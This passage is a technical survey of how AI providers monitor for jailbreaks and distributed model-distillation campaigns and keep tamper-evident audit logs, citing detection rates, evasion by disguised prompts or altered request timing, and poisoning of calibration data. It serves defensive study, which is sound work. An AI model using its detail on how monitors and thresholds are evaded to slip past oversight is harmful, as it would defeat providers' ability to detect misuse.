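A monitor that reads a whole conversation doesn't necessarily do better than one that reads a single prompt, even though it has more evidence. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a monitor that added up signs of harm over a conversation flagged 12.11% of the successful jailbreaks and 15.1% of the clean conversations, so a flagged conversation was slightly less likely to be a successful jailbreak than an unflagged one.

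Monitoring each conversation separately also loses evidence whenever the user starts a new one. *The Violation State* (2026) describes 30 separate ChatGPT sessions in which a user repeatedly triggered copyright refusals. Each new session began with no warning and no sign of closer scrutiny. This is weak evidence that OpenAI kept no record, because a slower system might have acted later. OpenAI may also treat copyright more leniently than attempts to find child abuse material, for which it suspends users.

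*Magnet* (2026) proposes tracking what a user has obtained across all sessions. The provider would assess what the answers so far enable the user to do, rather than try to infer intent from any one conversation. This is suited to detecting harmful projects whose individual requests look innocent. But a vaccine researcher may gather much the same knowledge as somebody planning an attack, and the provider would have to keep a record of each user's work for weeks or months.

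In the system that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) describe in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, a standard monitor first scores each request for signs of misuse. The system then clusters the request with similar ones from all accounts. When a cluster contains enough suspicious requests, a language model checks the most suspicious ones together to determine whether they belong to one attack. The shop's 3,000 product descriptions would form a large cluster but shouldn't trigger this review, because none of them is suspicious.

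Clustering also keeps the search fast. If a million earlier requests form 1,000 clusters, the system compares a new request with 1,000 cluster centres instead of a million embeddings. In simulated traffic, the system detected cyberattacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor and added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. This lead shrank as the share of harmless conversations grew, and the simulations had at most 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so the gain in real traffic may be much smaller. During two months of adversarial testing, the system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same prompts across accounts.

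## Detecting a campaign spread over many accounts

Clustering requests around suspicious ones works only if some requests look suspicious. In distillation, every prompt may be an ordinary maths or coding question, and an attacker with thousands of accounts can keep each account's volume ordinary too. The evidence is then in the traffic as a whole, where the mix of requests may change or a group of accounts may send requests about the same unusual topic.

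### Testing whether the mix of requests has changed

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two collections of embeddings differ. A provider can use it to compare a window, meaning a batch of recent requests from one account or many, with harmless requests from the past. With *x* and *x*′ for two past requests and *y* and *y*′ for two requests in the window, *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) gives a formula that amounts to three averages:

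MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

The function *k*, called a kernel, turns the distance between two embeddings into a similarity. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

*k*(*a*, *b*) = exp( −|*a* − *b*|² / (2*σ*²) )

Two identical requests have a similarity of 1, which falls to 0.61 at distance *σ* and 0.01 at distance 3*σ*. Providers can set *σ* to the median distance between pairs of requests, which *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) describes as a common choice.

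The first average is the similarity of past requests to one another, the second is the similarity of the window's requests to one another, and the third is the similarity between the two collections. If the window has the same mix of subjects as past traffic, all three averages are about equal and MMD² is close to zero. Suppose they are all 0.30. If many maths problems then arrive, the window's requests might become more alike (0.36) and less like past traffic (0.28), which gives

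0.30 + 0.36 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.10

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) set the detection threshold without any examples of attacks. They drew two batches from a pool of harmless requests, calculated MMD² between them, and repeated this 1,000 times. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the results. The detector then compares each new window with 20 harmless batches and flags it if the average MMD² exceeds the threshold.

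This threshold should give a false-positive rate of about 5%, but the measured rate was 0.3%, probably because an average over 20 batches varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. When Liu and colleagues used one batch instead of 20, the rate rose to 5.3%.

### Fourteen pairs of attack and normal queries

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairs of query collections, one from an extraction attack and one from normal use. In one pair, both collections were medical questions, and the normal ones came from real chatbot users. In several others, the attacker sent text derived from Wikipedia to a model that normally received film reviews or news. Each window held 1,500 requests, and the team varied how many came from the attack.

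For comparison, the team adapted six other detectors to the same windows. The table gives the percentage of windows that each detector flagged, averaged over the 14 pairs:

| Detector | No hostile requests (false alarms) | 5% hostile | 10% hostile | 25% hostile | All hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 100.0 |
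| SEAT (counts similar pairs) | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 100.0 |
| DATE (scores unusual text) | 12.5 | 39.7 | 56.7 | 86.1 | 99.3 |
| Pseudo-class energy (distance from clusters of normal requests) | 14.3 | 54.0 | 66.7 | 74.5 | 78.6 |
| CAP (how much of the subject the requests cover) | 16.8 | 26.4 | 34.8 | 61.9 | 95.4 |
| PRADA (pattern of distances) | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 77.8 |

Mahalanobis distance detected more of the windows with 5% hostile requests, but it flagged one harmless window in seven. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other detectors, because most were built to judge single inputs or whole accounts, and some were designed for images. In its original form, PRADA did even worse on text, raising an alarm for 51.6% of harmless users and 49.0% of attackers.

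MMD flagged an average of 59% of the windows in which 5% of requests were hostile, but the rate varied widely between pairs. It flagged every such window in two pairs and only 4% in two others, where the attack used Wikipedia text against models that answer questions.

Windows with few hostile requests are hard because the signal falls with the square of the hostile share. If a share *ρ* of the window is hostile and the rest is normal, then

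MMD² ≈ *ρ*² × (MMD² of an entirely hostile window)

When 10% of the requests in a window are hostile, the signal is a hundredth of its full strength, and at 5% it is a four-hundredth. A larger window helps because the random variation in MMD² roughly halves when the number of requests doubles. On five of the pairs, with 5% of requests hostile, Liu and colleagues found that MMD flagged 1.2% of 100-request windows and 74.4% of 1,500-request windows.

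By the same reasoning, a provider needs four times as many requests to detect half the hostile share. To detect a share of 0.05% as well as MMD detected 5%, it would need 10,000 times as many, or 15 million requests in each window. This would work only if normal traffic stayed the same, because changes in what ordinary people ask about don't average out in a larger window.

An alarm also applies to the whole window, so it doesn't tell the provider which accounts to investigate.

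### Looking for accounts that share an unusual interest

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026), an independent researcher, tried to find the accounts themselves. The study uses WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and treats each scrambled network address as an account. It adds a simulated campaign of 50 accounts that together send about 1,640 prompts a week, or 33 each, so no account stands out by volume. In the simplest version, the prompts come from a public collection of maths problems.

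The detector runs once a week:

1. It computes an embedding of every prompt and summarises each account's embeddings as a topic profile.
2. It compares each profile with all traffic from the previous four weeks, so that a popular subject doesn't count as unusual.
3. It measures how closely the accounts' deviations from normal traffic resemble one another, and selects the group that moves together most strongly.
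4. It scores the group. The score is high if the group's prompts concentrate on a broad subject without being near-copies of one another, since groups of harmless accounts often send near-copies.
5. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds 99% of the scores from past weeks.

Khilar tried three ways of selecting the group. The size-based version gives more weight to accounts that deviate further from normal traffic, while the direction-based version considers only the direction in which they deviate. The multi-group version also uses directions, but scores up to 20 groups and keeps the highest score.

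Suppose a profile has two numbers, one for maths and one for chemistry, and zero means ordinary interest. Two campaign accounts have profiles of (1, 0) and (4, 0), and a chemistry student has (0, 9). The student deviates most, so the size-based version may select the student and miss the campaign. The two campaign profiles point in the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 1, and each has a similarity of 0 with the student's. The direction-based version therefore groups the campaign accounts even though one deviates four times as far as the other.

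### Results on real chat logs

Khilar developed the detectors on 24 weeks of conversations. Results on those weeks are probably too good, because they informed the design choices. Khilar therefore fixed every setting and ran the detectors once on 17 later weeks. The table gives the percentage of those later weeks in which each version raised an alarm because of the added accounts, except in the false-alarm row, which gives the percentage of harmless windows flagged.

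| Accounts added to normal traffic | Size-based | Direction-based | Multi-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Simple campaign | 86 | 100 | 97 |
| Partly disguised campaign | 0 | 57 | 0 |
| Best-disguised campaign | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Harmless model evaluation, ten accounts | 87 | 100 | 97 |
| Harmless model evaluation, three accounts | 88 | 34 | 93 |

The three detectors caught the simple campaign in 86% to 100% of weeks, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. On the development weeks, monitors that judged each account separately caught it at most 1% of the time. The direction-based detector seems the most useful because it was the only one of the three that also caught partly disguised campaigns. It caught 50% to 57% of them in repeated runs, and 96% when Khilar applied it to each week's whole population instead of smaller samples.

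The false-positive rates are less certain than they look. The direction-based version raised no false alarms in the 960 windows from the development weeks. If the windows were independent, the true rate would very probably be below about 0.3%. But they came from only 24 weeks, and windows from the same week share users and events. Khilar calculates that the true rate could be as high as 12% if weeks are treated as the independent unit.

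The campaign accounts also made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each window. Fifty campaign accounts among 100,000 customers would be 0.05%. When Khilar enlarged the population so that campaign accounts were 2.5% or less of the total, no detector caught many campaigns while keeping false alarms low.

In these larger populations, the size-based version usually selected the wrong accounts. Its detection rate fell from 100% when campaign accounts were 20% of the population to zero when they were 0.5%. Yet the campaign's accounts, scored as a group, exceeded the threshold at every population size. The multi-group version found 93% to 100% of undisguised campaigns in populations of up to 10,000, but only with thresholds set from the test data. A provider could not set thresholds that way, and with the best threshold a provider could set, the version's false-positive rate was 5%.

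Chatbot conversations may differ from traffic from developers, whose software often sends the same kind of request all day. A network address is a poor substitute for an account. The study also left out accounts that sent fewer than ten prompts a week, and a patient attacker could hide among them.

### When ordinary users behave like a campaign

Ordinary users often send similar requests at the same time. Hundreds of students may submit the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's software may send one template from several accounts. A campaign is therefore visible only if it stands out more than the most distinctive harmless group of the same period.

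Khilar derives a bound for the worst case, in which a harmless group sometimes behaves exactly like the campaign. Let *π* be the share of weeks in which such a group appears and *α* the false-positive rate that the provider will accept. Then

detection rate ≤ *α* / *π*

Suppose a detector catches the campaign in half of all weeks. Because the harmless group looks identical, the detector also flags that group in half of the weeks in which it appears. If the group appears in 20% of weeks, it alone causes false alarms in 10% of weeks. To keep false alarms to 1% of weeks, the provider has to raise the threshold until the detector catches the campaign in at most 0.01 / 0.20 = 5% of weeks.

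The bound applies to any test that uses the same information. It has no effect when the look-alike group is rare. If the group appears in 0.5% of weeks and the provider accepts a 1% false alarm rate, *α*/*π* is 2, which rules nothing out. The bound also doesn't apply if the provider can use information that separates the two groups, such as payment details.

Resellers that forward real customers' requests, as in some campaigns reported in 2026, may come close to this worst case because their traffic could be statistically identical to normal traffic. However, a reseller that mixes many customers in each account might still look unusual. Khilar did not simulate a reseller.

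Benign coordination also changes over time. Khilar compared the strongest pattern shared between accounts with the strongest pattern after randomly shuffling prompts among accounts. The real pattern was 1.14 times as strong as the shuffled one in the development weeks, barely above chance, and 2.22 times as strong in the 17 later weeks. A provider would need to measure this on its own traffic before relying on a detection rate measured elsewhere.

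#### Why model evaluators set off the alarm

A company that compares models may send a whole set of exam questions from several accounts. When Khilar simulated this with a standard set of school maths problems, the size-based version raised an alarm in 79% to 80% of the development weeks, about as often as it did for distillation. Whether the evaluator used three accounts or ten made little difference.

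The detector responds when several accounts concentrate on a subject that is rare in normal traffic, which both evaluators and distillers do. Khilar had expected it to recognise machine-generated training questions especially, but it caught campaigns that used human-written questions in 94% of weeks and those that used generated questions in 79%. Evaluations that covered many subjects set off the alarm in only 2% to 7% of weeks, but a distillation campaign that covered many subjects did so in 1%.

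An alarm is therefore enough reason for someone to review the accounts, but not to close them. Providers could reduce the problem by asking evaluators to register.

### How long detection takes

A campaign that differs only slightly from normal traffic may escape in any one week, but the evidence adds up. If the weeks are independent and the campaign continues unchanged, the best possible test needs on average about

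ln(1/*α*) / *D*

weeks, where *α* is the accepted chance of a false alarm and *D* is the average amount of evidence that one campaign week provides. *D* is zero if campaign weeks look exactly like harmless ones. For a detector that raises an alarm in a share *p* of campaign weeks and a share *q* of harmless weeks,

*D* = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

With *α* and *q* both at 1%, ln(1/*α*) is 4.6, and the waiting times are:

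| Alarms in campaign weeks | *D* | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.61 | 3 weeks |
| 10% | 0.14 | 32 weeks |
| 2% | 0.0039 | 1,177 weeks, or nearly 23 years |

A small difference therefore helps the provider only if the campaign lasts long enough. If a detector fires in 10% of campaign weeks, an attacker who needs three months of answers would usually finish before the provider had enough evidence.

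The provider also doesn't know *p* in advance, so a real test takes longer. Khilar used a test that compares each week's score with past harmless scores and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%. Because the history was limited, no week could add more than about 2.24 of the 4.6 units of evidence required, so even an obvious campaign took three weeks to detect.

Acting on the first weekly alarm is faster, but false alarms accumulate. At a false-alarm rate of 1.9% a week, the chance of at least one within 16 weeks would be about 26%, and Khilar observed a false alarm in a quarter of the harmless runs.

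The delay matters because the attacker's model keeps improving. In Khilar's tests, a small model trained on the simple campaign's prompts and answers had gained 8.8 percentage points on the school maths problems after one week and 12.7 after three.

### Why thresholds go out of date

Khilar also ran the MMD test on the chat logs, where it did much worse than Liu and colleagues had found. On the development weeks, it caught the simple campaign 60% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 11.6%. The size-based group detector caught the same campaign 93% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 0.7%.

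Much of the difference probably comes from calibration drift, which occurs when normal traffic changes after the provider has set the threshold. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the harmless windows came from the same collection as the requests used to set the threshold. A provider has to judge this week's traffic against last month's. MMD compares the whole window with the past, so it responds to a new school term or a popular news story as well as to a campaign. The group detector's score compares the group's prompts with one another at two scales, so changes that affect everyone largely cancel out.

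Drift affected other detectors too. When Khilar set thresholds once on early weeks, detectors meant to have a 1% false alarm rate flagged 12% of later harmless weeks. Shuffling accounts from different weeks to simulate normal traffic did not help, because it removed the benign coordination that the detector has to tolerate. Setting thresholds on whole past weeks and updating those weeks regularly worked better. Even then, only the size-based group detector kept its false alarm rate near 1% when applied to whole weekly populations. The other methods in that comparison had rates from 2.9% to 14.2%.

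Drift does not fully explain MMD's missed detections. When Khilar used the test data to set every threshold at exactly 1% false alarms, MMD still caught only 58% of the simple campaigns, compared with 80% for the size-based detector. MMD was better overall at ranking campaign weeks above harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.94 against 0.88, but it did worse at strict thresholds because a few unusual harmless weeks scored as high as many campaigns. Providers have to use strict thresholds, so performance there matters more than the AUC.

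Distance from normal traffic also seems a poor sign of a campaign. Khilar found that the size-based detector caught about half of the campaigns whose MMD² from normal traffic was 0.035. The most distinctive harmless groups had a much higher median MMD², 0.145, yet the detector did not flag them.

Updating the threshold creates a different risk, because the recent traffic the provider assumes is harmless may already contain hostile requests. Liu and colleagues measured the effect by adding attack queries to the harmless pool. When the pool was 1% hostile, detection of windows with 5% hostile requests fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When it was 10% hostile, the detector flagged 93.9% of harmless windows and none of the windows with 10% hostile requests. Those windows had the same mix as the contaminated pool, so the detector classed them as normal and clean traffic as anomalous.

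The group detectors were also vulnerable to campaign traffic in the weeks used for calibration. Such traffic reduced detection of the simple campaign from 98% to 32% for the direction-based version and from 89% to zero for the multi-group version. A long history gives limited protection because the threshold is the score that 99% of past windows fell below, so contaminated windows can determine it once they make up more than 1% of the history.

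A provider can keep a fixed sample of old, trusted traffic, but that sample gradually stops resembling current use. On the development weeks, contamination had reduced the size-based version's detection rate to 12%, and a fixed sample brought it back to 44%, with 5.2% false alarms. Khilar recommends using fixed and updated samples side by side and checking how the thresholds change.

### What disguise costs the attacker

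Attackers can evade both kinds of detector, but disguising the requests may make the answers less useful. Liu and colleagues tested two disguises on one of their 14 pairs, in which the attacker copies a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. MMD detected 84% of windows with 5% hostile requests when the requests were undisguised, 70% with one disguise and 78% with the other. It still detected every window with 10% or more. The disguises also reduced the copied model's accuracy from 76.4% to about 67%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the copy lost roughly a third of its advantage over guessing.

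Khilar measured a larger loss from disguise by training a model with 360 million weights on each campaign's prompts and answers. The model initially solved 3.5% of the school maths problems. Training on 3,000 prompts and their answers from the undisguised campaign raised its score by 10.4 percentage points. The partly disguised campaign, which the direction-based detector still caught about half the time, raised it by 7.6 points. Campaigns that evaded every detector raised it by at most 4.4 points, or 42% of the undisguised gain.

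How much an attacker loses by disguising prompts depends on what their model can already do. A slightly larger model had learned most of the necessary maths before the experiment and mainly needed examples of the expected answer format. It gained 9.8 points from 100 prompts, and disguise did not measurably reduce the gain. An attacker who wants to refine an already capable model could therefore use few prompts and disguise them well.

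Khilar's figures come from one student model, one exam and two training runs. The exam had 400 problems, so 4.4 points is about 18 problems. The answers came from existing collections and logs rather than live queries to a leading model. The results support the idea that secrecy can hurt an attacker's results, but they are too narrow for a provider to estimate how much a real attacker would lose.

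### Starting from accounts the provider has already linked

Analysing requests works better when the provider already knows some of a campaign's accounts. Linkage connects accounts to one operator through payment, network or device data. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, for example, Anthropic reports attributing one campaign through request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. An attacker can hide some of these connections, so linkage may reveal only part of a campaign.

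The group detector can then search for the campaign's remaining accounts. Khilar assumed that linkage had identified 30% of a campaign's accounts and added the accounts whose deviations from normal traffic were most similar to theirs. This recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, where the detectors had struggled without the linked accounts. But Khilar set thresholds from the test data and assumed that the provider knew how many accounts to look for.

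The opposite order may work too. When the size-based version raised an alarm on the development weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. Investigators could look for the rest by checking whether other accounts share a payment card or network with the flagged ones.

Timing can provide another link. Campaign software often waits for one answer before it sends the next request. If eight such processes share 40 accounts, at most eight accounts are busy at any moment, and the total stays unusually steady as the accounts take turns. One way to measure this is

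*R* = (variance of the total number of active requests) / (sum of the variances of each account's number)

*R* is about 1 for unrelated accounts, because their activity rises and falls independently. If exactly eight requests are always active, the total never varies and *R* is 0.

Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, started with 20% of a campaign's accounts and used timing to rank other accounts. The ranking reached an AUC between 0.92 and 1.00 within 20 minutes for several common ways of distributing requests among accounts. This is a good ranking, but it can't be used as a ban list, because at an AUC of 0.92, on average 8% of harmless accounts rank above a given campaign account, or about 240 in a population of 3,000.

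An attacker could avoid this timing analysis without losing throughput when rate limits were loose. When the limits were tight and the attacker could run few requests at once, avoiding it cut throughput to 55–61% of the original. Rate limits can therefore make a campaign easier to detect even when they don't stop it.

Shared timing is evidence of shared software, but a legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts produced the same pattern. A more active test, which Khilar simulated for the earlier study, has the same weakness. It slows a flagged group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether other accounts take over the work. The test caught every campaign that moved its work this way, but it also flagged a harmless team with a shared work queue in 82% to 98% of runs. It took 12 weeks and slowed any innocent customers in the flagged group, so a provider would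 need other evidence before using it.

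## Audit logs: what to record and how to make tampering visible

A provider can link accounts or investigate a complaint only if it recorded the right details when the requests came in. The value of an audit log depends on how much of an event someone can reconstruct from it and whether outsiders have reason to believe nobody has changed it.

### The record of one image edit

The table shows what a provider could record for the request to put an envelope of banknotes in the councillor's hand. The values are invented.

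| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2026, 14:03:22 UTC |
| Account | u-58213, a code that stands for the customer |
| Inputs | The photograph, the mask and the prompt, or a hash of each |
| Model | The exact version of the image model |
| Seed and settings | Seed 4417; 1,024 by 1,024 pixels; high quality; standard moderation |
| Checks | Prompt filter, version 12: passed. Photograph and prompt together, version 7: passed, with a score of 0.41 against a threshold of 0.50. Output filter, version 9: passed |
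| Output | Where the finished picture is, and its hash |
| Later access | 24 March: reviewer 9 opened the photograph to investigate a complaint |

The provider stores the list that links account codes to customers separately from the logs, so an analyst can study an account's requests without learning whose they are. A plain hash of an email address is a weak pseudonym, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for a match. Mixing a key into the hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

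If the user doesn't choose a seed, the service picks one, and its log may be the only place where that number survives.

The log needs to record which version of the check produced each verdict. Otherwise an investigator might rerun an allowed request through a filter that the provider has since retuned, see it blocked and wrongly conclude that somebody overrode the filter the first time. The log should also include refused requests, since the provider can't count repeated attempts without them.

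Whenever someone opens a record, the service should log the access as a new entry that refers to the original. These entries can reveal an employee who looked at the councillor's photograph without a good reason.

### Content, hash, embedding or metadata

The provider has to decide how much of each input to keep. SHA-256, a cryptographic hash, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Unlike a perceptual hash, it changes completely if one pixel changes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

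The sizes below assume a 2-megabyte photograph and an embedding of 1,000 numbers.

| What the provider keeps | Size | What an investigator can establish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full content | 2 MB | What the user sent, and how a newer filter would judge it | The user's intention, in many cases |
| Cryptographic hash | 32 bytes | Whether a file in hand is exactly the one the user sent | What the file showed, if nobody has a copy |
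| Embedding | 4 KB | Whether the upload resembled a picture in hand | Whether it was the same picture |
| Metadata alone | About 500 bytes | Who sent requests, when and how many | Everything about the content |

Suppose the councillor finds the fake picture on a social network three weeks later and sends it to the provider. If the log has only metadata, the investigator can list the pictures made in the hour before the fake appeared. At the 5,000 images a second that OpenAI claims, that list would have 18 million entries. If the log also had a hash of each output, the investigator could find the right entry at once from the original file, but the councillor probably has only a copy from the social network, and social networks usually compress pictures, which changes the hash. With an embedding or a perceptual hash, the investigator could still find the entry, along with some similar pictures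 to rule out.

The investigator then needs to know what the user asked for. If the provider kept only a hash of the prompt, the investigator can test guesses, but a guess matches only if every character is right. Someone who steals the log can test guesses too, and short prompts are easier to guess. To prevent this, the provider can add a long random number to each prompt before hashing it and store the number separately from the log.

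Embeddings also depend on the encoder that made them. A provider that replaces its encoder can't compare old embeddings with new ones unless it keeps the old encoder or the original content.

Storage costs are a reason to keep less. Storing a 2-megabyte photograph for each of 3 billion images would take 6 petabytes a week, while storing only the hashes would take 96 gigabytes. A provider could keep hashes and metadata for every request, and full content only for flagged requests or for a few weeks. It would then lose the councillor's photograph and the prompt if no filter flagged them and she complained after they were deleted. Privacy law also limits how much a provider may keep and for how long.

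### Large files in Amazon's logs

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models from several companies through Bedrock. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes the logs that Bedrock's customers can keep. Logging is off by default. When a customer turns it on, each entry records the time, the account, the caller's identity, a request number, the model, the input and output, and the number of tokens in each. Bedrock fills in every field itself except optional tags, so a developer can't mislabel the caller or the model by mistake.

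A log entry can hold up to 100 kilobytes each of input and output. Bedrock stores larger texts, and binary data such as images, as separate files in Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service, and the log entry then contains only the file's location. Customers who send logs only to CloudWatch, AWS's service for searching logs, get no copy of these files unless they specify an S3 location.

The customer also chooses which kinds of data to log. AWS's *LoggingConfig* lists separate switches for images, audio and embeddings. A company that left the image switch off might have a record of the sentence about banknotes, which is harmless on its own, but not of the photograph sent with it.

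The documented format has no field for a hash of the separate file, so someone with access to the storage could replace the photograph with another under the same name without changing the log entry. A customer can make such a replacement detectable by computing the hash when the request is made and storing it with the entry. The format also has no separate field for the results of safety checks, so the customer may have to record those too.

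### Hash chains

A hash protects one file, but someone could change the file and its hash together. A hash chain makes this harder by including the previous hash in each new one. With *e*ᵢ for entry number *i*, *H* for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data end to end, the rule is

*h*ᵢ = *H*( *h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ )

In a toy version, each entry is a number and the hash starts at zero. For each new entry, the program multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the entry and keeps the last three digits.

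| Entry | Value | Hash | Hash if someone changes entry 2 to 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 012 | 012 |
| 2 | 45 | 417 | 418 |
| 3 | 7 | 934 | 965 |
| 4 | 88 | 042 | 003 |

Changing the second entry changes every hash after it. An auditor who wrote down the last hash, called the head, as 042 can recompute the chain from the entries, get 003 and conclude that someone has altered the log. The toy rule is easy to defeat, because anyone can work out a change to entry 3 that brings the head back to 042. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

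### Why someone else should hold the head

The chain does not protect against an intruder who can rewrite the whole log, including the head, because the intruder can change an entry and recompute all the later hashes. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a logging library for AI workflows, measured about 44,600 chained entries a second on one processor core. At that speed, an intruder could rebuild a chain of a million entries in about 22 seconds.

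The provider can sign the head with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but an intruder without the secret key can't sign a false head. An intruder who takes over the machine holding the secret key can use it, so some designs derive a new key after each entry and erase the old one. The intruder can then forge only entries from the break-in onward.

A signature doesn't protect the log from the provider, which can rewrite it and sign it again. If the councillor sued the provider for letting the picture through, the provider would have a reason to change the recorded verdict of a check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes this objection to AWS CloudTrail, which protects records of cloud activity with hashes. Its users have to trust AWS as the operator, and that trust fails when the operator is a party to the dispute.

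The provider can fix this by sending the head to an outside party, such as an auditor, a timestamping service or a public blockchain. The outside party receives only 32 bytes, which reveal nothing practical about users' requests. If the provider sends a head every hour, it can secretly rewrite at most the last hour of entries.

A dishonest provider could still keep two versions of the log and give a different head to each of two outsiders. The outsiders would notice only if they compared heads. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents RuntimeGuard-AI V2, which records policy decisions about AI requests. It lets outsiders verify signatures, but it has no protocol for outside witnesses to compare what they have seen.

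### Merkle trees

To check one old entry against the head of a hash chain, an auditor needs every later entry. In a log of a million entries, this can mean 32 megabytes even if the chain contains only a 32-byte hash of each record. A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, makes the check much smaller. Take eight entries:

1. The program hashes each entry, which gives eight hashes.
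2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four.
3. It repeats this to get two hashes, then one. The last is called the root.

Suppose an auditor wants proof that entry 3 is in the log. The provider sends the entry and three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8 together. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of the three in turn and compares the final hash with the lodged root. If they match, the log contains entry 3 exactly as the provider sent it.

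Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries needs a proof of about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed a 3-kilobyte proof. The auditor sees only hashes of other customers' records, which makes it easier to prove one entry without exposing anyone else's.

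Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, uses Merkle trees to prove that an entry is in a log and that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older one. The second kind of proof, called a consistency proof, lets a witness check that entries have only been added, without downloading the log again.

A provider can delete a record without breaking the hash chain or hash tree if that structure contains only a hash of the record and the provider keeps the content elsewhere. It can then erase a photograph, for example, and leave the hash in place.

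### What the proofs leave open

None of these methods can prove the log is complete, because an entry that the service never wrote leaves no gap in the hashes. Ordinary configuration can cause such omissions. For example, Bedrock logs calls made through one of its endpoints (the addresses to which software sends requests), but AWS says it doesn't currently log calls made through others, even when they use the same kind of interface.

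A crash can also lose an entry if the service sends the picture before saving the record. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 addresses this by making explicit, for each request, whether the record is safely stored when the system acknowledges the request. With this approach, each request may have to wait for storage.

The service can also give every user a signed receipt and let them demand proof that the matching log entry exists. This helps an honest customer in a dispute, but whoever made the fake bribe is unlikely to report a missing record. For detecting misuse, it seems better to compare the number of log entries with an independent count, such as the billing records.

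The proofs also don't show whether an entry was true when the service wrote it. If a thief used a stolen key, the log names the wrong customer. If a filter failed to run but the software recorded "passed", the chain preserves the false entry.

One way to test a log entry is to rerun the request and compare the results. This requires the same model, which the provider may have changed or retired. Even with the same model, seed and settings, the result can differ on other hardware, because computers round numbers and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors add millions of numbers in an order that can vary with the chip and with how many requests they handle at once. In text generation, a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally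 likely tokens is chosen, and everything after that token may change too.

An investigator therefore can't treat a different hash as evidence of a false record. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking the output of language models run on someone else's computers, allows for harmless numerical noise when it recomputes results. A picture that looks nearly the same supports the log entry, but the investigator must decide how large a difference to accept.

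### What verifiable logs cost

Hashing adds little time to each request. *AuditWeave* reports a rate of 44,600 entries a second, or about 22 microseconds each. That is 93 times as long as adding an unprotected record to a list in memory, but a model usually takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds to answer. For a 50-millisecond answer, hashing adds about 0.04%. The comparison with a plain list isolates the overhead of integrity protection and doesn't measure the overhead of storing large photographs.

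A poor implementation can waste much of this advantage. Adding an entry to a Merkle tree of a million entries should require only about 20 new hashes above the entry. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports that a check of its own code for a sensor data log found that the program had rebuilt the whole tree for every batch, and that a counting error had produced detection accuracies above 100%.

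Proving which model gave an answer takes more data. A provider could log the name of an expensive model while running a cheaper one. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes an audit for this kind of substitution:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the model it claims to run.
2. For each answer, the server saves the model's scores at each choice of token and sends the user a commitment to them, which fixes the values without revealing them.
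3. An auditor sends queries that look like an ordinary customer's. After each answer, the auditor reveals who they are and demands a proof that the computation matches the published model.

The server has to commit before it knows which queries are audits, so it can't behave honestly only for the auditor. *IMMACULATE* estimates that even the largest open models need about 1 kilobyte of saved data per token and calls the overhead negligible. For a 500-token answer this is half a megabyte, compared with about 2 kilobytes for the text itself. The added time may well be negligible, but the storage would not be if the data were kept for six months. The auditor asks for proof immediately, so the server may be able to delete most of the data soon afterwards.

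*VeriLLM* similarly commits to the model's internal states in a Merkle tree and picks some at random to check. It claims to detect a server that skips layers or uses less precise weights. These checks verify the computation, but not who sent the prompt or whether the service logged every request.

*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) makes every log record the same small size, so storage needs are predictable. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) puts events from a model's fine-tuning, deployment and monitoring into one tamper-evident log. An investigator could see, for example, that a developer had retrained the model the day before a failure. According to the paper, its Python prototype fits into existing software with modest effort. The paper leaves open whether having such a log changes how developers behave.

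### Recording duties in the EU AI Act

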